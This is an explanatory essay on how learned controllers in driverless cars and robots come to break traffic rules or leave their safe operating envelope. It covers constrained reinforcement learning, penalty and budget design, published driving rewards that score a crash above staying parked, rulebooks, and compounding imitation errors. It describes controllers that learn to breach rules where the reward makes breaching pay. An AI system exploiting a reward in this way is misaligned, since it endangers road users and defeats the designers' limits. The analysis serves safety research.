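# How learned controllers break rules and leave their safe operating envelope

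## What learned controllers are and what limits they are given

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands, such as a thermostat or the software that steers a driverless car. Engineers wrote out the rules for older controllers, but a learned controller gets at least part of its rules from data or trial and error. Researchers and companies have put learned controllers into cars, aircraft, robots and industrial plants. Waymo, an American robotaxi company, says its cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver.

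All these machines work under limits that they sometimes break. For example, a car may drive through a stop sign, or a drone may tilt too far to recover. A departure is any action that breaks a stated rule or takes the machine out of its safe operating envelope, the range of states and conditions in which it can avoid harm. The term applies whatever the cause. To find the cause, an investigator needs to know which limits the makers gave the controller and in what form.

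### The control loop and where a policy comes from

Control runs in a loop. The controller observes, decides and acts; the action changes the world, and the controller observes again. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review of the field, write one turn of the loop as

x(k+1) = f( x(k), u(k), w(k) ), with u(k) = π( x(k) )

Here x is the state of the machine at time step k (for a car, its position and speed), u is the command (throttle, brake, steering), and w is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind. The function f describes the physics, and the policy π maps what the controller observes to what it does. The controller chooses only u. Designers often know f only in part, as when a robot arm may pick up a load of unknown weight. Each command also changes the state from which the next one starts.

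One way to train a policy is to have it imitate an expert. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) began this way in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*. They had the expert, a hand-written program, drive through the towns of the CARLA driving simulator, and collected about 20,000 images with the matching commands. They then trained a model to reproduce the throttle and steering, using the squared difference between its commands and the expert's as the error. A second error term covered written explanations. A policy trained this way can learn to copy the expert's braking without any measure of its purpose.

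Reinforcement learning tries out actions, scores them, and adjusts the policy to make the score, called the reward, as high as possible. In their second stage of training, Dagda and colleagues had the model propose four alternative commands for the same scene. A program projected each command a short way into the future and scored the result. Training then shifted the policy toward the commands that scored above the average of the four.

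A policy can also change while the machine is running, which is called online training. Control engineers have long used a version of this called adaptive control, in which the controller keeps re-estimating a few unknown quantities and uses the estimates to adjust itself. Brunke and colleagues warn that such controllers tend to overfit to the latest observations, and that their estimates are not generally guaranteed to converge to the true values.

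A road vehicle's driving policy usually stays fixed on the road and is retrained between software releases. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two training loops, both run off the vehicle. In one, the driving model practises in simulation for rewards and penalties. In the other, software flags poor driving in the fleet's logs and generates better alternatives as training data, and the company releases the retrained model only after it has passed simulation tests and a safety review. WP.29, the UN's vehicle-standards forum, recommended in *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) that updates to AI software should not significantly change certified functions without renewed certification. A policy that updated itself on the road would be hard to reconcile with that recommendation.

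### Learned and hand-written parts together

Few deployed systems are entirely learned. Tesla's comes close, by its own account. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company dropped its older modular code because "codifying human values was really difficult". Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that the usual contrast between Tesla as the learned system and Waymo as the hand-written one is exaggerated. Waymo also trains its driving network end to end. Wayve advertises a single network for the whole task, but its own diagram shows a separate "safety expert" component. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA runs a learned driving system beside what it calls a classical safety stack.

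A safety filter checks each proposed action and changes it if it would break a limit. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes a very simple one. Its rules come from established models of safety and vehicle dynamics, and each reduces to a single bound on throttle, brake or steering. When a command breaks a bound, the guard substitutes the closest safe command without changing the learned policy. The guard relies on the driving model for signals about the scene, so a rule about pedestrians can do little to protect a pedestrian missing from those signals.

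The checker may itself be partly learned. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an independent onboard layer that tests every proposed path against physical constraints and traffic laws, and calls that layer "AI-based". The limits can therefore be explicit even when a trained model is used to check whether a path respects them. If such a car runs a red light, the fault could lie in the policy, the checker or the perception system that feeds them.

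### Physical limits, rules and the operational design domain

Some limits are physical. Brunke and colleagues separate limits on commands, such as the maximum force an actuator can deliver, from limits on the state, such as staying in the lane. An engineer can usually write either kind of limit as an inequality and check it at every time step.

Traffic law is looser. Rule 125 of the UK Highway Code advises drivers to adapt their speed to the road, the traffic and the weather, but leaves the driver to choose the speed. To make the rule checkable by a program, Dagda and colleagues set a speed threshold for each of four factors (road layout, other road users, weather and visibility) and took the lowest. The violations they report are therefore violations of their reading of the Code, and a team using other thresholds would count differently.

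The operational design domain limits where and when the system may drive. It consists of the operating conditions for which the makers specifically designed the system, including place, time of day, weather and type of road. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, takes this definition from the engineering standard SAE J3016. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that may run only inside a mapped area, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. ASAM, a standards association for the car industry, gives the example of a motorway system that may run only on divided four-lane roads in dry conditions.

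Driving outside its domain counts as a departure even if a car drives faultlessly, because its makers never undertook to show that it was safe there. Under the guidance in the University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, makers should show that the vehicle is safe within the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing over to a human or by entering a condition of minimum risk.

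These demands are becoming law. UN News reported in June that WP.29 has adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The draft required manufacturers to describe the domain's geography, roads, weather, lighting and traffic, according to the law firm Sidley (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must also show that their systems obey traffic rules through simulation, track testing and real-world trials, according to the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International.

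### Encoded, penalised or never given

A rule can legally bind a car's owner even if the controller was never designed or trained to follow it. If engineers have encoded the rule, some part of the system blocks or replaces any command that would break it. If they have only penalised violations, breaking the rule lowered the reward during training, but nothing blocks such a command on the road. Brunke and colleagues draw a similar distinction formally, between hard, probabilistic and soft constraints. A hard constraint must hold at every step, and a probabilistic one must hold with at least a chosen probability. A soft constraint adds a cost when the system violates it, or caps the expected total of such costs. The weaknesses of this approach are a subject for the theory of constrained learning.

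*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) shows how much hard constraints can improve driving planners' results in simulated road scenes built around 34 traffic signs. A run counted as a success only if the car obeyed the sign and reached its destination. Eight planners with no access to the signs succeeded in 2.9 to 9.0% of cases. The researchers then constrained the planners' actions near a sign, for example by requiring firm braking before a stop line, without changing their architectures. The same eight succeeded in 64.3 to 80.0% of cases. The largest increase, from 2.9 to 80.0%, was for a planner trained by reinforcement learning on a reward for completing its route.

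These rates come from scenes designed to trap the planners, for instance by making the forbidden road the shortest way to the destination, so they don't show how often planners fail in ordinary driving. The planners that were given the signs also received them as data and didn't have to read them through a camera. The weakness isn't limited to learned planners, since five of the eight were versions of a hand-written car-following formula, and these scored 7.2 to 9.0% without the signs.

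A policy can also learn a rule from examples. Smirnova and colleagues retrained one planner on successful drives that obeyed the signs, and its score rose from 5.9% to 72.3%. When they removed the signs' identity from its input, its compliance on the same scenes fell from 90.3% to 28.9%, so most of what it had learned depended on that information.

A controller trained to imitate an expert can copy the expert's rule violations. After imitation training alone, Dagda and colleagues' model always met their safe-speed rule in clear weather and on wet roads, but only 43.6% of the time on icy ones. They explain that the expert did not always comply either. The model also failed to slow in every scene where a pedestrian had priority. Imitation training had not scored either rule. Once the reward scored both, compliance on ice rose to 100%, and compliance with pedestrian priority rose to between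 86 and 100%, depending on the training method. Following distance barely improved.

The figure for ice comes from a test that scored predicted commands on recorded scenes, using a model of motion that leaves out tyre slip. It shows that the policy chose a speed below the threshold for ice, but not that the car would have kept its grip.

Whether a controller was given a rule also affects what to call its failure. Human errors are classified by what the person knew and intended, and in that sense a planner that never received a sign cannot have disobeyed it.

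### Safe now, and able to stay safe

Take a car travelling at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. If it brakes at a steady rate a from speed v, it stops in a distance of

d = v² / 2a

On a dry road where it can brake at 6 m/s², that comes to 400/12, or about 33 m. On a slippery road where it can brake at only 3 m/s², it is 400/6, or about 67 m.

Suppose there is a stationary obstacle 40 m ahead. On the dry road, the car can stop with nearly 7 m to spare if it brakes at once, but a delay of a third of a second uses up that margin. On the slippery road, the car can no longer stop in time, even though it has not hit anything yet and may be well under the speed limit. Under full braking, it reaches the obstacle about two and a half seconds later, still moving at 12.6 m/s. To stop within 40 m on that surface, it would have needed to be travelling at about 15.5 m/s or less.

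*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) gives the two conditions separate names. The safe set contains every state that meets all the constraints now. A policy's feasible set contains only the states from which that policy will keep meeting them. On the slippery road, 40 m from the obstacle, the car is in the safe set but outside the feasible set of every policy that relies on braking.

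The feasible set depends on the policy as well as the physics. On the dry road, the car at 40 m can still stop in time, but a policy that never brakes harder than 4 m/s² needs 50 m and will hit the obstacle. Hao and colleagues tested this in a similar simulated braking task. They trained controllers with five methods and started each from the same 15 combinations of distance and speed. Controllers from three of the methods violated the stopping condition from at least one starting point.

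A monitor that checks only for contact would record nothing in the example until the crash. Many driving rules work as earlier warnings. A minimum following distance, or a lower speed on ice, keeps the car in states from which it can still stop. The operational design domain can set a limit even earlier, since a motorway system restricted to dry roads should not be driving on this surface at 20 m/s. However, the system still has to detect the change in the road while more than 67 m remain.

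### Departures without harm, and harm without departures

A controller can leave its safe operating envelope without crashing. If the obstacle on the slippery road is a stopped car that pulls away a second later, only the other driver's timing prevents a crash. Running a red light at an empty junction is also a departure that causes no harm. Dagda and colleagues count failing to slow for a pedestrian with priority as a violation whether or not a collision follows. Counting only collisions would miss nearly all such events.

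Harm can also occur when the controller breaks no rule and keeps the car inside its envelope. Suppose a pallet falls from a bridge 20 m ahead of the car on the dry road. The car needs 33 m to stop under full braking, so it hits the pallet, again at 12.6 m/s. An envelope strict enough to allow for falling pallets would prevent any car from driving under a bridge at a useful speed. Every practical envelope rests on assumptions about what other people and objects will do, and harm can occur when those assumptions are wrong.

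A clean record against one rule is even weaker evidence that a controller stayed within its safe envelope. For one mandatory-direction sign, the retrained planner of Smirnova and colleagues complied in 100% of runs but collided in 37.5% and left the road in 28.5%. Many of those runs must have left the safe envelope, but a checker built only to test compliance with the sign would not record that.

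## Theory: why maximising reward can break a limit

A controller trained by reinforcement learning may break a rule because breaking it scored well. This can happen even if the designers included the rule in the training problem and the training worked as planned. Most training methods weigh breaches against gains, and for some breaches the gain outweighs the penalty.

### A limit on the average

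The standard way to train under a limit is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a model of step-by-step decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance. Each step earns a reward r. The constrained version adds a cost c, which might be 1 whenever the machine breaks a rule and 0 otherwise. Training then looks for the policy that solves

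maximise E[ r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T ] subject to E[ c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T ] ≤ d

Here E is the average over all the trips the policy might produce, T is the last step of a trip, and d is the cost budget. Many versions also discount later steps, so they count slightly less.

Suppose the designers set a budget of 0.1 breaches per trip on average. A controller that breaks the rule once on each of 10 trips in every 100, and obeys it on the other 90, meets this budget exactly. So does one that breaks the rule ten times on a single trip in every 100 and obeys it on the other 99.

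Maximising reward also determines which trips the policy breaks the rule on. Suppose that breaking the rule would save 1 second on one trip, 2 seconds on another, and so on up to 100 seconds on the hundredth, with one point of reward per second saved. If the best policy breaks the rule on ten trips, it does so on those where it saves 91 to 100 seconds. The breaches therefore cluster where obeying the rule would lose the most time, perhaps in heavy traffic, and a test on quiet roads could miss all of them.

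A designer may want to limit the chance of any breach during a trip. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is not equivalent to limiting expected cost. A controller that breaks a rule on only 5% of trips, but 20 times on each of them, averages one breach per trip. It would meet a 10% limit on the chance of a breach but exceed a limit of 0.1 expected breaches per trip by a factor of ten. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves that the two limits coincide if a trip can contain at most one breach.

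*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a stricter version, in which the total cost must stay within the limit with probability 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compares this with a limit on the average in a tiny problem, where one action earns a point of reward and does a unit of damage, and the other ends the run. Under a strict limit of five units, the best policy takes the damaging action five times and then stops. Under an average limit of five, the best policy takes it with probability 5/6 at each step. That policy averages five units of damage, but about a third of its runs exceed five and 13% exceed ten.

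A limit on average cost can also produce strange decisions partway through a task. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describe a rover choosing between two tunnels. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, while tunnel B is certainly clear. Driving over rocks costs 10, and the expected cost must not exceed 5. The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time. If it reports rocks in A, the optimal policy still sends the rover into A, even though the expected cost of entering has risen to 0.8 × 10 = 8, which is over the limit, and B is still available.

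At the start, the sensor is equally likely to report rocks (expected cost 8) or no rocks (expected cost 2), so the overall expected cost is 5. The low-cost cases offset the high-cost ones. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction" and show that it follows from how the problem is posed, whichever algorithm solves it. They propose requiring the expected total cost to stay within the budget after every new observation. The underlying inconsistency has been known since the 1990s. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) revisits a 1996 example by Haviv, in which the best policy from the first state stops being the best at later ones, and resolves the inconsistency by adjusting the limit at each later state for the budget already used.

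### A price for each breach

Algorithms often solve the constrained problem by turning the limit into a price. The Lagrangian form combines reward and cost in one quantity:

L = E[total reward] − λ × ( E[total cost] − d ), with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ is the number of reward points subtracted for each unit of cost. Training improves the policy with λ held fixed, then raises λ if the average cost is above the budget and lowers it if the cost is below. In the example of the 100 trips, any λ between 90 and 91 gives the right result, because only the ten largest savings exceed it. By choosing a budget of 0.1, the designers have in effect set the penalty for a breach at about 90 seconds of travel time.

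Many designers add a fixed, hand-picked penalty for breaches to the reward instead of setting a budget. The number of breaches then depends on how much each breach saves. If roadworks doubled every saving in the example, a penalty of 90.5 points would lead to breaches on 55 trips instead of 10.

Sometimes no fixed penalty for breaking a rule will keep breaches at a chosen rate, such as one in ten trips. Suppose that each second saved earns one point and that breaking the rule saves exactly 60 seconds on every trip. The best policy then breaks the rule every time if the penalty is below 60 points, and never if it is above 60. At exactly 60, all policies score the same, so the reward doesn't steer training towards one breach in ten trips. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a constrained problem whose optimal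 policy no weighted sum of rewards can produce.

In practice the multiplier may swing back and forth during training, changing the policy as it does. Hao and colleagues warn that multiplier methods can be unstable for this kind of reason. The average over training might meet the budget, but a company that freezes the policy for release gets the version from that moment, which may exceed it. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by making the multiplier an input to the policy and continuing to update it while the policy runs.

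*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) derives finite bounds on the penalties above which every optimal policy keeps its expected cost within the limits. In that analysis, the penalties must go to infinity to guarantee that every trip stays within them. Training also becomes harder in practice because, as Hao and colleagues note, rarer violations provide less to learn from.

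### The closed lane

Suppose a controller is driving a car towards a lane that may be closed for roadworks. Using the lane saves 60 seconds, worth one point each, but entering it when it is closed incurs a 70-point penalty. If the controller puts the probability of closure at 100%, entering scores 60 − 70 = −10 and staying out scores 0, so it stays out.

Suppose a parked van hides some of the cones, and the perception system puts the chance of closure at 80%. The expected penalty falls to 0.8 × 70 = 56 points, so entering has an expected score of 60 − 56 = 4 points and the controller enters. It would enter whenever the estimated chance of closure was below 60/70, or about 86%. If the perception system's probabilities are accurate, four out of five entries made at an estimated 80% chance of closure are into closed lanes.

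A network can learn to enter closed lanes without calculating this sum. If its training included many half-hidden closures and entering them scored better on average, it will have become more likely to enter them. The example also assumes that entering a closed lane saves the full minute. Barriers or trenches at the end of some closed lanes would reduce the average reward for entering, but only if the training scenes included them.

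Doubtful recognition and low priority can combine to weaken a limit, because the controller multiplies the penalty for entering a closed lane by the probability that the lane is closed. A controller that is 80% sure and faces a penalty of 70 points behaves like one that is certain and faces a penalty of 56. An investigator who sees only the car entering the lane cannot tell the two apart, which matters for the actual closed-lane incidents in defect filings. To separate them, the investigator needs the probability that the perception system gave at that moment and the penalty that the designers used in training. Each number may look reasonable by itself, since 80% is a respectable confidence for half-hidden cones and the designers did set the penalty higher than the value of the time saved.

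Raising the penalty helps, but it also causes unnecessary detours. To keep the car out, the penalty must exceed 60 points divided by the probability that the lane is closed: 75 points at 80%, 120 at 50% and 600 at 10%. With a penalty just above 600, the car will take the long way round even when a lane is 90% likely to be open, and nine out of ten of those detours will be unnecessary.

### Why the best policy often sits on a limit

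If reward keeps rising with speed up to the speed limit, the best permitted speed is the limit itself. It is lower only if something else, such as a bend or passenger comfort, makes going slower earn more reward. The same happens with cost budgets, as in the damage example, where the best policy used up its whole allowance.

Real machines never hold a speed exactly, because of hills, wind and sensor error. If a car aims for the limit and its errors are as likely to be high as low, it will speed half the time, even though its average speed is legal.

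The usual answer is to aim below the limit. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s. They exceed 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time, so aiming 1.645 × 0.5 = 0.82 m/s below the limit cuts speeding from 50% of the time to 5%. A margin of 1.16 m/s would cut it to 1%.

The margin reduces the reward because it makes each drive longer. With a limit of 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), a 10 km drive takes 720 seconds at the limit and 765 seconds with the 0.82 m/s margin. At a penalty of one point per second, the margin lowers the reward by 45 points per drive. If the reward penalises time but not brief overshoots, training will remove the margin.

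A 5% chance of exceeding the limit at each speed reading becomes a much larger chance over a whole drive. If a drive had 100 readings with independent errors, at least one would be over the limit on 99.4% of drives. Keeping all 100 readings within the limit on 95% of drives would require doubling the margin to about 1.64 m/s. Real errors persist from one moment to the next, so the margin needed for those 100 readings lies between about 0.82 and 1.64 m/s.

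Training adds another source of error because the algorithm has to estimate the breach rate from a finite number of trial runs, so a policy that appears to be just within its limit may exceed it. Mestres and colleagues prove that, under their algorithm, a policy that starts out safe will with high probability exceed its limit by no more than a fixed amount, which depends on the bias in the estimates and on a sampling error that shrinks with more runs. Designers who want the original limit to hold can tighten it by that amount.

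One of Mestres and colleagues' two conditions requires about 166,000 runs for each policy update to keep the sampling error in the breach rate below one percentage point, with a failure probability of one in a thousand per update. The number of runs required by the other condition grows with the number of parameters in the policy, and the overall assurance weakens with every update. They acknowledge that the version they ran on robots does not meet all the assumptions of the proof.

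### Rewards in published driving research

Penalties as low as the one in the closed-lane example are easy to find in research on driving. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving. They studied ten of the reward functions closely, mostly by writing to the researchers for missing details, and could estimate the score of a whole trip for nine of them.

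Knox and colleagues first compared two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher score. One was the reward published with the CARLA driving simulator in 2017, which gave a point for every metre of progress. On a 1 km route, the crash trip scored 501, nearly all of it for the 500 m before impact, and the parked car scored 0. By their account, total collision damage took off 0.00002 points. Another reward, for a roundabout task, gave points for speed every tenth of a second and deducted 10 for a collision. The crash trip scored 601.5 and the parked car scored −50.

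One of the seven came from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say it should not be judged by real-road standards. The other six were for ordinary driving: three more systems trained in CARLA, a highway driving policy and the two just described.

Two reward functions did rank the parked car above the crash. For these, Knox and colleagues calculated how much risk each would accept, by finding the success rate p at which driving and staying parked score the same:

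G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the total score of a trip. For a system that learned to cross intersections with blocked views, the scores were −1 for staying put, 0.8 for success and −10.1 for a crash. That gives p = 0.835, so this reward favours crossing even if one attempt in seven ends in a crash. Converted to distance, it accepts a crash every 0.11 km. The stricter of the two, for a system called LeTS-Drive that drives through crowds, accepts one every 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is about 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 to 17.

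The distances are rough because they assume trips of only 20 m and 40 m, and the figure for drunk teenagers is an estimate. But these errors would have to be enormous to close a 2,000-fold gap. The calculations also leave out discounting, which most of the papers used in training. Including it would probably make little difference for the seven papers in which the crash scored higher, because the car earns its points before the crash, so discounting would shrink the penalty more than the points.

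These scores do not mean the trained cars crashed at such rates. All nine rewards scored a completed trip above a crash, so training still had a reason to avoid collisions. But when the safe option is to wait or not to go at all, the rewards favour taking the risk. All nine come from research papers, so they are weak evidence about the rewards companies use in cars on public roads.

Researchers had a reason to keep penalties low. A policy crashes often early in training, and if each crash carries a large penalty, it may learn to stay still. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that drives reasonably well, or increasing the weight on collisions as driving improves. The eight teams that described their design process had all adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the car's behaviour looked satisfactory. A reward tuned this way may suit only the scenes where the team tested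 it.

Knox and colleagues also found that at least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, as well as results. One reward penalised changing lanes, which would discourage moving over to give a pedestrian more room. Obeying the law was especially hard to score because fines, court time and prison have no common unit. They suggest expressing everything in money as one solution, as the US Department of Transportation does when it values a statistical life ($11.6 million in 2020).

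Reward design has not changed much since. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) criticises recent research for still neglecting it, and *SafeAlign-VLA* (2026) still adds up weighted scores for trajectory quality, avoiding risk and reaching the goal. The reward in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for success and deducts 10 for hitting another vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. A stationary car earns nothing for speed or progress. If only the points at the end of a trip are counted, driving scores higher than staying parked once the chance of success passes 10/35, or 29%, when every failure is a collision with a vehicle, or 38% when every failure is a collision with a pedestrian. This reward alone would not rule out driving at those odds, though a separate safety constraint could.

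### Penalties, hard constraints and ranked rules

Instead of setting a penalty for a breach, designers can forbid it outright with a hard constraint, or rank the rules so that no gain on a lower rule makes up for a breach of a higher one. The table shows how each approach works for the closed lane. The hard constraint and the ranked rule both apply when the chance of closure exceeds 10%, a figure chosen for illustration.

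| Form of the rule | Certainly closed | 80% likely closed | 5% likely closed | Certainly closed, but the only way to avoid a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 70 points | Stays out | Enters | Enters | Enters if a crash costs enough points |
| Penalty of 700 points | Stays out | Stays out | Enters | Enters if a crash costs enough points |
| Hard constraint | Stays out | Stays out | Enters | Stays out and crashes |
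| Ranked below avoiding crashes, above saving time | Stays out | Stays out | Enters | Enters |

Penalties are the easiest to use with standard training methods, but making some far larger than others only approximates a strict ranking. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, used this approach in a planner that solves an optimisation problem ten times a second. They sorted nine families of driving rules into four tiers (safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency) and gave each tier a much larger penalty than the one below. They state that a large enough benefit in a lower tier can still outweigh a safety violation. Their planner is not learned, but a weighted reward has the same weakness.

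Their planner also squares each violation before penalising it, so small violations incur almost no penalty. Suppose that each m/s over the speed limit gains one point, and that a violation of s m/s loses 100 × s² points. The best choice is then s = 0.005 m/s. Replacing 100 with a larger number makes s smaller but never zero. Without the square, a penalty of 100 × s would make s = 0 the best choice. Hajieghrary and colleagues knew this but chose squares because their solver ran more reliably with them. They avoided a strict ranking because solving several problems in sequence at every cycle takes longer.

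Hard constraints remove the trade-off, but sometimes no action satisfies all of them. A car has no permitted action if it is too close to an obstacle to stop and may not cross the solid line beside it. Its designers must decide in advance what it does in that case. Perhaps for this reason, Hajieghrary and colleagues kept only the physical bounds on acceleration, steering and speed as hard constraints, so their controller could violate even the collision avoidance constraint.

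A safety filter imposes hard constraints on each action as the machine runs. Imposing them during training is more difficult. *Position* (2025) argues that deep learning should use constraints for non-negotiable requirements, but concedes that training may oscillate or diverge, and that a policy that meets a limit on its training data may break it on new data. It adds that policies trained with penalties may also fail on new data.

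Ranking rules by priority is meant to resolve conflicts between them. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the system used at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it. A speed limit rule could measure the time spent above the limit, and a rule against hitting people could measure the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies. A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority, which may leave some pairs unranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-priority rule less. No outcome is forbidden, so there is always a least bad choice. For example, a car that cannot stop for an obstacle will cross a double line if the other lane is empty.

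The order of the rules can determine which vehicle a car hits. In one test, Censi and colleagues made two vehicles appear about 12 m ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 m/s, one driving the wrong way in the car's lane and the other in the opposite lane. The car could not stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner steered the car into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down. When the rulebook ranked collisions that were the car's fault as worse, the planner kept the car in its lane, and it hit the wrong-way vehicle.

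People have to choose this order. Censi and colleagues used about 15 rules and estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. They put human safety at the top but considered the order of the other groups open to debate, and they wanted public regulation to settle the parts that concern safety and liability. The right order can also change with the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026) gives the example of an ambulance on duty, for which progress may rank above some rules of the road, so that it may drive against traffic.

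*The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) tested how well one rulebook matched public opinion. In the study, 65 people watched pairs of simulated drives and picked the more reasonable one, giving 40,560 judgements in total. Experts had written the rulebook's 14 rules without seeing these data. The rulebook left 118 of the 1,682 pairs unranked and agreed with the crowd's combined judgement on 78.9% of the rest. The median participant agreed with the crowd 84.1% of the time, so the rulebook came fairly close to a typical person. The scenes were all sunny and had no traffic lights or stop signs.

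Another weakness of the original rulebooks is that they rank outcomes only after the fact, when it is known whether the lane was closed. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) extends them to decisions made in advance. It gives each rule a threshold and a measure of risk, such as the expected violation or the average of the worst cases. Only risk above the threshold counts as a violation.

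Without a threshold, the car would avoid every lane that had any chance of being closed, even 0.1%, however much time the lane would save. If the designers set a threshold, they are again allowing a certain rate of breaches. At 10%, for example, the car freely enters lanes that are 9% likely to be closed, and it will break the rule in about one in eleven of them.

Ranking the rules therefore addresses low priority but not doubtful recognition. All four controllers in the table enter a lane that the perception system rates as 5% likely to be closed. If the system has never encountered this kind of barrier, that 5% may be badly wrong, and reordering the rules will not correct it.

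## Theory: unfamiliar conditions and learning during operation

A controller may misjudge unfamiliar conditions no matter how well its designers chose the reward. It can encounter such conditions because of its own small errors or because the world has changed since training. If the controller keeps learning while the machine runs, that learning can also make safe behaviour unsafe.

### How small errors add up

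A controller trained to imitate an expert learns only from the states the expert visited. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so recordings of one contain few examples of a car with two wheels on the verge. If the car drifts there under the controller, the controller has little training data for that position. Its next command is therefore more likely to be wrong and may take the car further off the road.

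Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Suppose that, in the states the expert visits, the controller chooses a different action from the expert's with probability ε. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is the total expected cost over T steps. Then

J(controller) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The square arises because there are T steps at which the first mistake can happen, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps.

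Suppose a controller makes ten decisions a second and errs once in 10,000 decisions. A one-minute drive has 600 steps, so it would contain 0.06 mistakes on average if mistakes had no after-effects. The bound on the extra cost is 600² × 0.0001 = 36. On a ten-minute drive, the average rises tenfold to 0.6 mistakes, while the bound rises a hundredfold to 3,600.

This is a worst case, but a controller that never recovers comes fairly close to it. If every step after the first mistake is also wrong, the ten-minute drives contain about 1,490 wrong steps on average. However, 55% of the drives are perfect, and the other 45% average about 3,300 wrong steps. A test on recordings of the expert would show only that the controller was 99.99% accurate.

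Mistakes do less damage when the expert can recover from them quickly. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show that the extra cost is at most uTε, where ε is the error rate in the states that the controller itself reaches and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If an expert driver can correct any mistake within two seconds, or 20 steps, u is about 20, and the bound for the ten-minute drive falls from 3,600 to 12.

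To get a low error rate in those states, the controller needs training data from them. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects this data in rounds. The expert drives first, and the controller trains on the recording. Then the controller drives, and the expert gives the right action for each state the controller reached. DAgger adds these states and actions to the data, retrains the controller on all of it, and lets the controller drive again.

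DAgger was tested in a kart-racing game, on a track floating in space that the kart could fall off. Ordinary imitation of a human player did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and showed no recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, which added one lap of data per round, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. Controllers trained by ordinary imitation often got stuck when they ended up right against one. DAgger's controllers learned to get free, because their training data included situations that their own mistakes had led to.

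Falling off the track in a game harms nobody, but on a real road DAgger would get its most useful data by letting the car leave its lane, which could hurt people. The method lets the expert take the controls part of the time in early rounds, which reduces these mistakes but doesn't eliminate them.

Errors can grow even faster when commands vary continuously, as a steering angle does. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the expert and the controller are simple and the system looks benign. If a car's distance from its intended path grows by 5% at each step, with ten steps a second, a 1 mm error becomes 13 cm after ten seconds and 17 m after twenty.

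If the machine is unstable, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can avoid compounding errors. If it is stable, plain imitation avoids them when the demonstrations are spread widely enough. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies this remedy and another, in which the controller commits to a short sequence of actions at a time. It also cites a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues that changing the training loss alone may remove the extra error on long tasks when actions are chosen from a fixed list. That fix does not carry over to continuous control.

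### When the world changes

Distribution shift is any difference between the situations in training and those in use. Wear, weather or maintenance can cause it, and so can compounding errors, even when the environment does not change.

Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, tested a change of this kind on the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. They trained a policy for a million steps with soft actor-critic, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and then froze it. After running the frozen policy for 200,000 steps, they halved the damping in all the joints, as might happen if someone oiled them. The robot's performance dropped drastically because the policy still chose torques suited to the original damping.

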